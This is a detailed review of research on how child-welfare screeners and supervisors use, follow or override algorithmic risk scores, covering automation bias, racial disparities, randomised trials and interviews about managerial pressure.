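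Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. When investigators then visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, but only 15 percent of the rest. The investigators had not seen any score, so this is good evidence that the screeners had noticed a real difference between the cases.

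Staff were also less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was displayed by mistake. They screened in 66 percent of all reports that displayed the label, but only 57 percent of those that should not have had it. This comparison comes closest to testing an override, because the label set a default and a supervisor had to approve any departure from it.

The evidence on labels shown by mistake is also the weakest. The extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, published in 2022, includes regressions on 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, adjusted for month, individual screener and type of allegation. Only 41 of those reports had displayed the label by mistake. If the earlier figure of 57 percent rests on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the true rate could easily be the same as for correct labels.

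The regressions provide tentative evidence of automation bias. The odds of investigation were roughly two and a half times as high for reports with a mistaken label as for comparable reports with a correct score and no label. When staff investigated the mislabeled families, the visit seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance. Screeners may well have rejected some wrong labels and followed others.

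The finding about scores that were too low is the stronger one, but differences between families also complicate it. The odds that screeners would screen in an underscored family were about 70 percent higher than for other families with the same correct score. Screeners who had merely worked out the correct score from the records would have treated both groups alike. The fault could hide only records that existed, so it did not affect families at random, and those it affected seem to have been at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed. Screeners might have investigated many of them regardless of the score they saw.

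Low scores also had no default decision attached at the time, because the low-risk protocol did not yet exist. A screener who investigated a family with a misleading score of 5 was disregarding information rather than overriding a recommendation. Today the software might preset that report to screen out. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether staff catch such mistakes when the decision is filled in for them.

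The fault study shows that these screeners did not follow the score blindly. They could read the underlying records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Other workers may lack these advantages.

### Staff who learned the job with the tool

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether that earlier experience mattered by examining 28,736 decisions that 76 screeners made between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Another 16 were classed as junior because they started after the tool was introduced. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff who helped with the caseload.

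Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Across the whole scale from 1 to 20, the increase was about 15 points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners. Senior screeners were also more likely to investigate at every score. The difference was about 10 points at the bottom of the scale and 4 at the top, so the two groups disagreed most about families the tool rated low-risk.

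Senior staff may have followed the score less closely because they learned the work without one and have other ways of judging a report. This explanation fits the temporary staff less well, since their decisions tracked the score about as loosely. They may have used the tool too seldom to come to rely on it. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced screeners, so some of the difference could be due to complexity that the data do not capture.

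Experience did not make staff better at coping with the software fault either. Senior, junior and temporary screeners all compensated for low scores to a similar degree. That is mildly reassuring for an agency whose experienced staff are leaving, but every screener in the study worked alongside colleagues who remembered how decisions were made before the tool. Presumably far fewer such colleagues remain ten years after its introduction.

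The researchers did not judge whether senior or junior staff made better decisions. Newer screeners may have agreed more closely with the score because they used good information that their colleagues ignored, or because they had less information of their own to weigh against it. One of Allegheny County's aims was greater consistency. In 2019 the county acknowledged that its first evaluation had found no evidence of this among the 11 senior screeners, although the evaluation could have detected only a very large change in so small a group.

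### Black and white families

The findings on race appear to conflict because the researchers were answering different questions. One group concluded that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities, and another concluded that the tool had reduced racial disparities in the workers' decisions.

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed that under full automation the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They first estimated the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under full automation and 9 with workers deciding. County employees then told them that some identification numbers in their data were wrong and supplied a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the corrected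 data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, Jan 2015 – Jul 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, Aug 2016 – May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, hypothetically, Aug 2016 – May 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

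The automated system in the last row would also have investigated many more families. Based on the published counts, it would have screened in about 59 percent of these Black and white children, compared with about 47 percent for staff. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the choice of threshold. In their original analysis, Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap with workers than with the algorithm alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20, but the difference was among the largest at 15.

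The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by capping the hypothetical system at the number of reports staff actually screened in for investigation. The system would then have screened in 66 percent of reports involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff screened in 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points. The finding therefore holds up, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures.

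Staff decisions were less unequal because staff also relied on things the score left out, not because they treated the score differently according to race. The same analysis found no sign that they were more willing to follow it for Black families than for others. The American judges in Albright's study showed a different pattern.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied how decisions changed after the tool was introduced. They applied difference-in-differences to reports from 2010 to 2020, comparing the change in the investigation rate for one group with the change for another. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After its introduction, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly among high-scoring reports. Among families with the same score, it shrank by 3.1 points.

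The researchers also looked at removals from home within three months, using abuse reports as an additional comparison group. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate all abuse reports, so the tool could not have affected whether staff investigated them. The racial gap in removals fell by about 1.7 points more among reports that staff could screen out, which was nearly half of the original gap. A general change in the county is therefore less likely to explain the result. The researchers could not use the same check for screening decisions, because staff investigate every abuse report with or without the tool.

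GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) raises the question of how a tool with more unequal recommendations could lead to more equal decisions. This could happen if workers override some of the recommendations. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families have high scores. Investigating all the high-scoring families and no others would produce a gap of 20 percentage points, which overrides could narrow.

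Suppose that, without the tool, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 55 percent of high-scoring white families. Among low-scoring families, they investigate 40 percent of Black families and 30 percent of white families. They would then investigate 58 Black families and 40 white families, a gap of 18. If the score leads them to investigate 75 percent of high-scoring families and 35 percent of low-scoring families regardless of race, the totals become 59 and 51. The gap falls to 8 because staff no longer treat families with the same score differently and still depart from many of the recommendations.

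Almost all of the improvement in this example comes from investigating more white families. Something similar may have happened in the county, where Rittenhouse and colleagues report in a working paper that staff became more likely to investigate high-scoring white children. Whether the change is progress depends on whether those children needed protection.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with full automation as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the 18-point gap to argue that the tool made the county's decisions more unequal. But full automation is the relevant comparison for studying overrides, since it is what would happen if staff always accepted the tool's advice.

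The studies differ on how much the tool changed. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell only slightly after the county introduced the tool, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found a gap of about 9 points both before and after. Both analyses end by mid-2018, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues include later versions of the tool and a much longer period before it. Their larger effect might come from the newer versions and firmer protocols, or from the earlier starting point. Two of the Rittenhouse study's three authors built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclosed in 2023.

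The county's own evaluations suggest that racial disparities narrowed modestly. The first, which Allegheny County summarised in 2019, found smaller disparities in the share of children whose cases the agency opened for services. In the second, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that differences in screening and service decisions generally narrowed by 2021. Some gaps in outcomes over the following six months narrowed, while others widened. They could not fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of the pandemic or of new policies introduced alongside the tool.

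There is fairly strong evidence that staff using the tool made less unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap that existed before it was introduced is weaker but still reasonable. Neither result shows that staff overrode the right recommendations, because the gap can also shrink when staff investigate the wrong families in more equal numbers.

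### Why the outcome rarely settles it

An agency's records contain only what happened after the decision the worker made. To judge an override, one would also want to know what would have happened if she had followed the tool. If she screened out a report that the tool recommended investigating, nobody visited the family, so there is no record of what a visit would have found.

Agency records can make overrides look more accurate than they were, because the decision to override affects the outcome. Suppose the tool recommends 100 investigations and supervisors screen out all 100 reports. Investigations would have led judges to remove children from 20 of the homes, but without them only 4 removals follow over the next two years. In the records, the supervisors appear to have been right in 96 cases, although the tool's prediction of what would follow an investigation was correct in 20.

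The records can also be distorted in the opposite direction, making a sound override look unnecessary. For example, a screener may investigate a family despite a low score, after which the mother gets treatment for her addiction and the child stays at home. Because no removal took place, the investigation looks unnecessary, even if it kept the child safe. Removal is also an imperfect sign of harm because it is a decision made by the agency and a judge.

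Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. To score the tool, they had to use outcomes that followed the workers' decisions. On their original data, the tool was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, Stapleton and colleagues got 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers. They no longer think the data support a conclusion about which was more accurate.

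Both figures are close to chance, which reflects the measure more than the performance of the screeners or the tool. In interviews, workers made clear that they were not trying to predict the events the researchers counted.

Other outcome measures have similar problems. Allegheny County looked at how often screened-out children were reported again within two months. The rate did not fall after the county introduced the tool, and it rose slightly among children aged four to six. But the county had just stopped requiring a home visit for most children of that age, so the rise may be unrelated to the scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that by 2021 fewer than 1 percent of screened-out children were removed from home within six months. This may be because staff were good at choosing which reports to close, or because no one investigated the reports they closed.

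Agencies can learn more about overrides that lead to an investigation than about those that screen a report out. If a screener disregards a low score and an investigator who has not seen the score finds that the family needs services, that finding gives the screener's decision some independent support. The results on underscored families are therefore the most convincing part of the fault study. No such check exists for the 39 percent of reports that supervisors screened out against the automatic default, though a county would most want to examine these overrides after a child's death.

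A county could fill part of that gap by sending caseworkers to a random sample of the families whose high-risk reports its supervisors had screened out. In the tool's first years, Allegheny County already used a suitable procedure, a short home visit called a field screen, for about a tenth of the reports that staff could screen out. The visits would intrude on some families whom a supervisor had decided to leave alone, so the sample would have to be small. They would also give screeners feedback on their decisions. Before the tool, Rittenhouse and colleagues write, screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made their recommendations, so they had little opportunity to improve.

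## What experiments show

Agency records can't show what would have happened to a family if staff had decided differently, but an experiment can estimate this on average. If staff see scores only for a randomly chosen group of families, that group should otherwise be like the rest, so any large difference that appears later is probably due to staff seeing the scores. Some researchers have run such trials with social workers and real families. Others have given people invented cases, which let the researchers control the advice, including making some of it wrong.

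### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* reports the fullest of these trials, which the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whole households to groups, and each household stayed in its group even if it was reported again.

Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. One member read out the caller's full account, and then another, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. For families in the treatment group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score most prominent. For families in the control group, it showed no score, and the team carried on as usual.

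The screen also showed the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. This was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. The teams seem to have discussed only the score. A 15 sounds much closer to a 20 than 14 percent does to 48 percent, although workers knew the scale was uneven.

The model used several hundred pieces of information, mostly about the family's history with the agency, and workers could look up nearly all of it themselves. The model did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult the model's score but did not require them to, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of cases.

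The tool did not recommend actions or preset decisions, so the teams had nothing to override in the strict sense. The trial therefore tests whether staff decide better with a score they are free to disregard, not what happens when they must reverse a default, as supervisors do in Allegheny County.

### Less harm without closer agreement

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not write. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and confirmed maltreatment, into one index. Children whose teams had access to the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index. For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial did 0.46 standard deviations worse than the others. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower when teams had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children rather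 than 17.

This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. If the score had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 5 percent of the time for the index and about 7 percent for injuries. The researchers had named the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and a simpler count of visits gave a weaker result. They detected no change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between groups of children, but the researchers have since traced that result to a statistical software problem and no longer consider the narrowing distinguishable from chance.

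The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score. They were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring families than low-scoring ones, and seeing the score barely changed that. It did change which families they chose. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited in the treatment group, where teams had seen it, and 6 percent in the control group. Children whom teams screened out also seemed to come to less harm if the team had seen a score. Nobody investigated those children in either group, so the difference probably reflects better choices about whom to investigate.

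The score helped even people who did not follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past left teams more time to think about the new allegation, and there is some support for this in the teams' notes. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

Another explanation is that the children at highest risk are not necessarily those who would benefit most from a visit. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score during the previous year, and another investigation might have done little for them. A manager who judged these teams by how often they agreed with the score would have concluded that they were ignoring it, even though their decisions had improved.

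The trial also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the true size of the change is very uncertain.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

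The algorithm alone did not decide any family's case in the trial, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

The researchers started with the control group, where the records already contained the outcome whenever the teams' decision matched the rule. For children whom the teams had investigated but the rule would have left alone, they assumed that losing the investigation would have done no harm. For children whom only the rule would have selected for investigation, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the harm the child had suffered, trying a range of values for that benefit. Because the assumption about lost investigations favours the algorithm, the result is close to the best the algorithm could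 have achieved.

Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, when the two did about equally well. One reason is that more than half of the children had no hospital visit after the report, so an extra investigation could not have lowered their measured harm. The researchers conclude that people with the tool probably outperformed the algorithm. But the difference in harm could have been due to chance, so the evidence that the teams did at least as well is stronger than the evidence that they did better. The algorithm would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them any further.

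A county might instead keep its teams and require them to investigate the highest scores. To estimate what this would add, Grimon and Mills looked at families who scored 20 and were not investigated. Children in these families later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average in the control group, where teams did not see the score, and about 0.1 above it in the treatment group, where they did. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Teams without the score had missed some children in serious danger, and teams that saw it seem to have found many of them, so a requirement to investigate would add much less. This comparison comes closer than Allegheny County's records to testing decisions that go against a high score, because the hospital records show what happened to the children nobody investigated.

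### Other evidence from real cases

In a second randomised trial, social work supervisors acted more in line with the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

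The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits. Some of it could come from the foster placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Still, the two trials suggest that staff can benefit from a score whether or not it leads them to intervene more often with high-scoring families.

A less controlled test, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), used an unintended limitation of the software in a large county in the western United States. The software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. A family's session seems to have depended mainly on when the report came in, which has little to do with how dangerous the home is. The arrangement therefore resembles random assignment, and the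 average score was 11 in both sessions. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial.

The resemblance is imperfect because teams sometimes passed cases they had no time for to a later session, and the mix of families and allegations differed somewhat. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, a larger gap than any of the paper's estimates of the effect of having the score available. Comparing the same sessions before and after the tool's introduction would help correct for such differences. The paper describes its method this way, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible.

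The results also depend on whether one compares cases where the score was available or cases where a team used it. The table gives the estimated change in the investigation rate, in percentage points, adjusted for supervisor, date and type of case.

| Predicted risk | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
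| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Comparing decisions by whether the tool was available is more reliable than comparing them by whether teams opened it, because teams that chose to open it may have differed from those that didn't. When the tool was available, decisions moved modestly towards the score, with fewer investigations at the bottom of the scale and somewhat more near the top. Haim and Vaithianathan, however, emphasise the reduction for low-risk families and report no effect at higher risk. Because of problems with the design, even the direction of these small changes is uncertain.

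The county attached no recommended action to any score, so the study gives no override rate. However, the dashboard coloured the scores from green to red, and the researchers compared families with almost the same predicted risk on either side of each colour change. Moving from orange to red raised both the chance of an investigation and the chance that it would be formal. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and one had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected, so chance may explain part of the pattern. If the effect of red is real, staff may have treated the colour as a recommendation.

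The tool's influence faded after the first months, although teams opened it more often. Staff may have learned from the tool or stopped paying attention to it. Haim and Vaithianathan think agencies face a dilemma, because a voluntary tool may stop having any effect, while a firmer rule takes away discretion. They suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and let teams override it if they give reasons, but they did not test this.

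### Experiments with invented cases

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. All participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

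None of the experiments found automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. However, this comparison would not have revealed whether people relied too heavily on both.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of who had made the prediction. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the pattern could return as the memory fades.

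In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers selectively trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgment.

Trusting a tool more when it agrees with one's own judgment is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer and a tool are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. When they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time, so the officer has good reason to trust the tool more. The Dutch experiment with teachers is stronger evidence of a problem, because a teacher's ethnic background is no reason to believe a prediction.

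### Overseeing an algorithm that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory algorithm if they knew about its bias. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking, so it did not test how social workers would respond.

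The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid trust. They then trained algorithms to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version left both out. The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one version or none, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers warned those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

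Even when the algorithm's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair version of the algorithm than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The discriminatory version still affected them. Without advice, they tended to favour women. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

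Reviewers can override an algorithm often and still let its bias affect their decisions. Suppose an algorithm recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants. Without it, reviewers would select 500 men and 500 women. If they follow it 55 percent of the time, they override it 450 times but still select 550 men and 450 women.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with the fair algorithm, with the discriminatory one and with no algorithm. The researchers conclude that professionals overrode the fair algorithm partly to suit their own preferences, but their data support a more limited claim. Participants seem to have applied their preferences to every decision rather than using them to choose which advice to accept.

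In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 participants discussed how they made such decisions. They wanted better guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends clear guidelines, continuous monitoring and data for decision-makers on their own performance. Like Green, the researchers want institutions to do more of the work that policies now leave to individual reviewers.

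### Changing the conditions of an override

None of these experiments tested whether social workers make better use of a score if they must first record their own judgment, give written reasons or take more time. The evidence on these measures comes from other fields.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that make people think before they accept an algorithm's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An agency that chose its software based on staff preferences might therefore reject the most effective version.

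The Colorado teams heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, which gave them a chance to form a view. But they did not record that view, and the order was the same for every family, so the trial can't show whether hearing the allegation first helped. A county could test this by having randomly chosen teams record a provisional decision before they see the score. It could then count how often the score changed a team's mind, which a concordance rate does not measure. Committing to an answer might make people slower to accept good advice, so the county would also have to check whether the final decisions were better.

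Explanations did not clearly help staff judge algorithmic recommendations. Selten and his colleagues found that they had no effect on police officers' trust in the recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who received advice could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but they still passed on some of the algorithm's bias. The Colorado teams' decisions improved even though they had no explanation of individual scores. A parent may still need an explanation to challenge a decision, but an agency shouldn't assume that explanations will help staff catch errors.

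According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for a decision. *Computer Says No* (2021) attributes this to people examining decisions more thoroughly and considering more information.

How often staff override a tool may depend on which decisions they have to justify. Allegheny County's original rules required written reasons for rejecting the automatic screen-in label but not for following it, which made agreeing easier. If staff had to give a short reason for every decision, agreeing would take as much effort as overriding. A trial could compare the two rules fairly cheaply.

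Time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, according to the same review in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The Colorado tool helped most in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. However, discussion length was not randomly assigned, and teams probably spent longer on harder cases, so longer meetings may not explain the benefit.

### Why the two kinds of experiment differ

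In most of these experiments, people departed freely from the algorithm's advice. Colorado's teams did not do measurably worse when they departed from the score, but the European professionals lost money by departing from the advice.

The most likely reason is that Colorado's teams had information the model lacked, namely the caller's account. The European professionals saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic algorithm used. They could not discover anything like Meehl's broken leg, so most of their departures from the algorithm could only add error. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the Colorado tool left out the current allegation, since this reminded workers that they had something to contribute. If so, a newer tool that also uses the text of the referral might predict better but give staff less reason to depart from it.

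Experience and training may also matter. The European participants hired staff or approved loans for a living, but in the experiment they predicted how strangers would perform in an arithmetic test or a game. The Colorado workers were making a decision that was part of their job. Before the trial, they had also worked through examples of when not to rely on the score, such as when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history. The European participants said they lacked similar guidance.

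The stakes also differed greatly. The European professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average in the experiment, while a screener's mistake can leave a child in danger. Higher stakes could make people check a recommendation more carefully, or defer to it for fear of blame. An invented case is a poor guide to which will happen in a real agency.

Finally, the Colorado workers made decisions in teams that talked until they agreed unanimously, so a worker who wanted to dismiss a score had to persuade the others. Larger teams achieved greater gains in equity on some measures, although the county did not assign team sizes at random. A screener who works alone might not do as well with the same tool.

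Invented cases are better than trials with real families at exposing selective adherence, because researchers can change a teacher's ethnic background and leave everything else the same. The Colorado teams could have protected children better on average even if some members believed a high score more readily about one kind of family than another, and the trial would not have detected this difference.

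## What interviews and observation show about managers, supervision and blame

Trials can estimate how much a score changes decisions, but they reveal little about what workers say to one another when they set a score aside. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of such conversations in Douglas County, Colorado. The county ran a randomised trial of its own risk score and filmed the meetings where teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. Recordings of 41 of the 52 filmed meetings were usable. They covered 207 reports, only some of which went to teams that could see a score.

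### Forty-one recorded meetings

The teams reviewed a family's history and the new report, then discussed the case before anyone opened the score. They spent about 12 minutes on an average report, but less than three on the initial discussion. Like Allegheny County's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. That chance was 35 percent at a score of 20 and under 5 percent at scores below 9.

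The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but were frustrated by scores in the middle. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated report opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. On another case, a worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also displayed the chance of removal, which was less than one in twenty for a score of 8, but the teams never discussed the percentages. They seem to have taken 8 for a middling score because the scale went up to 20, although it indicated fairly low risk.

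When an extreme score matched the team's view, the workers acknowledged it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. When a score differed from the team's judgment, the workers looked for what was wrong with it, saying that it leaned too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or missed the context. In a neglect case with a score of 19, a worker argued that the boy did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school. The team screened the report out.

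Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did leave out the new report. Others were mistaken. One worker reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Workers who misunderstand a model can still be right to disagree with it, but their reasons won't help anyone find its faults.

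A high score changed a decision only twice, both times leading to more scrutiny of the family. One team planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but after seeing a score of 16 it took another look at some lacerations that might have come from scratching. Another team planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation.

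The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no association. But the test was weak because there were so few reports. Within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence because they record workers declining to change their minds. However, the workers knew that researchers were filming them, and the tool was new. A team that has used a score for years, under managers who track its use, may behave differently.

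### What Allegheny County's screeners knew and guessed

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours at Allegheny County's hotline office, watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, all of whom had volunteered for the study. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Most of the findings therefore depend on what people said about their work.

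The screeners often knew things about a family that were not in the model's data. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. This real case is close to Meehl's hypothetical one of the broken leg. In another case, the score was low, but staff screened the report in because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no data on the visit.

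Screeners also considered why people were calling. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and past reports raise the score. A screener who has spoken to people on both sides may recognise the reports as retaliation, but the model only counts them. Since 2018 the model has included the new allegation, but only as a broad category such as neglect or caregiver substance abuse.

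These accounts help explain how staff could have noticed the misleading scores during the county's software fault. They do not show how often the screeners' extra knowledge led them to the right decision, because the researchers did not follow the families afterwards.

The staff knew much less about the model itself. The county publishes a lot of documentation online, but it gave its own screeners little detail so that they could not adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Instead, the screeners experimented by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, and sometimes by running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

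Many of the staff's guesses about the score were right, such as that past referrals and younger children raise it. But they also believed that a larger family always meant a higher score, although extra children lower it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the inputs. Surprises like this led some staff to distrust the tool in general. At least one worker limited the types of allegation they entered to avoid raising the score unfairly, which the county had tried to prevent by keeping the model's details from staff.

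About four years earlier, staff in the same office had seemed more comfortable with the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, includes two surveys from the tool's first year. In the second, 17 of 18 screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and all 18 felt adequately prepared to use it. But only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately, and 13 had occasionally seen a score that seemed wrong.

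The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The survey asked screeners to rate their own understanding but did not test it, and people may think they understand a tool until it surprises them. The county had also replaced the model twice by the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, and four of their nine screeners had never done the job without it. The survey is a better guide to how common an opinion was because it reached 86 percent of the screeners. Even if none of the thirteen volunteers in the other study held a particular view, as many as a fifth of similar workers might.

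### Safe tonight, or at home in two years

Officials and screeners had long disagreed about whether to focus on immediate safety or longer-term risk. During the first evaluation, a member of the county's quality and analytics teams pointed out that the tool and the screeners defined "risk" differently. A colleague thought someone should keep reminding people that the score was not about the current allegation, because they forgot.

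Kawakami and colleagues found the same mismatch years later. Some workers accepted that a long-term forecast might complement their focus on immediate safety, but they did not know how to combine the two. Others thought a two-year forecast should not be used in a screening decision. One screener objected that the county's involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children."

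Because of this mismatch, a worker may override a score without thinking it is wrong. One supervisor described reports about teenagers missing school that scored high because of the family's long involvement with public services. A worker who screens out such a report might accept that the teenager is fairly likely to enter care within two years but still see no reason to send an investigator about truancy.

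Most of the workers said the score played a minor part in their decisions, and some said it never changed them. One screener who said this then changed a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in while a researcher watched. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the mandatory threshold. A researcher relying on an interview alone would have concluded that the tool did not influence this screener, and any of the interview studies could have misjudged people in the same way.

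### When managers count overrides

Some screeners felt they had to follow the tool, although the written policy did not require it. Several workers described monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk default. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in certain months. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that screeners brought her reports with a high score and a mild allegation and asked whether they had to assign them for investigation. She said she helped them think it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Some staff admitted that they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment.

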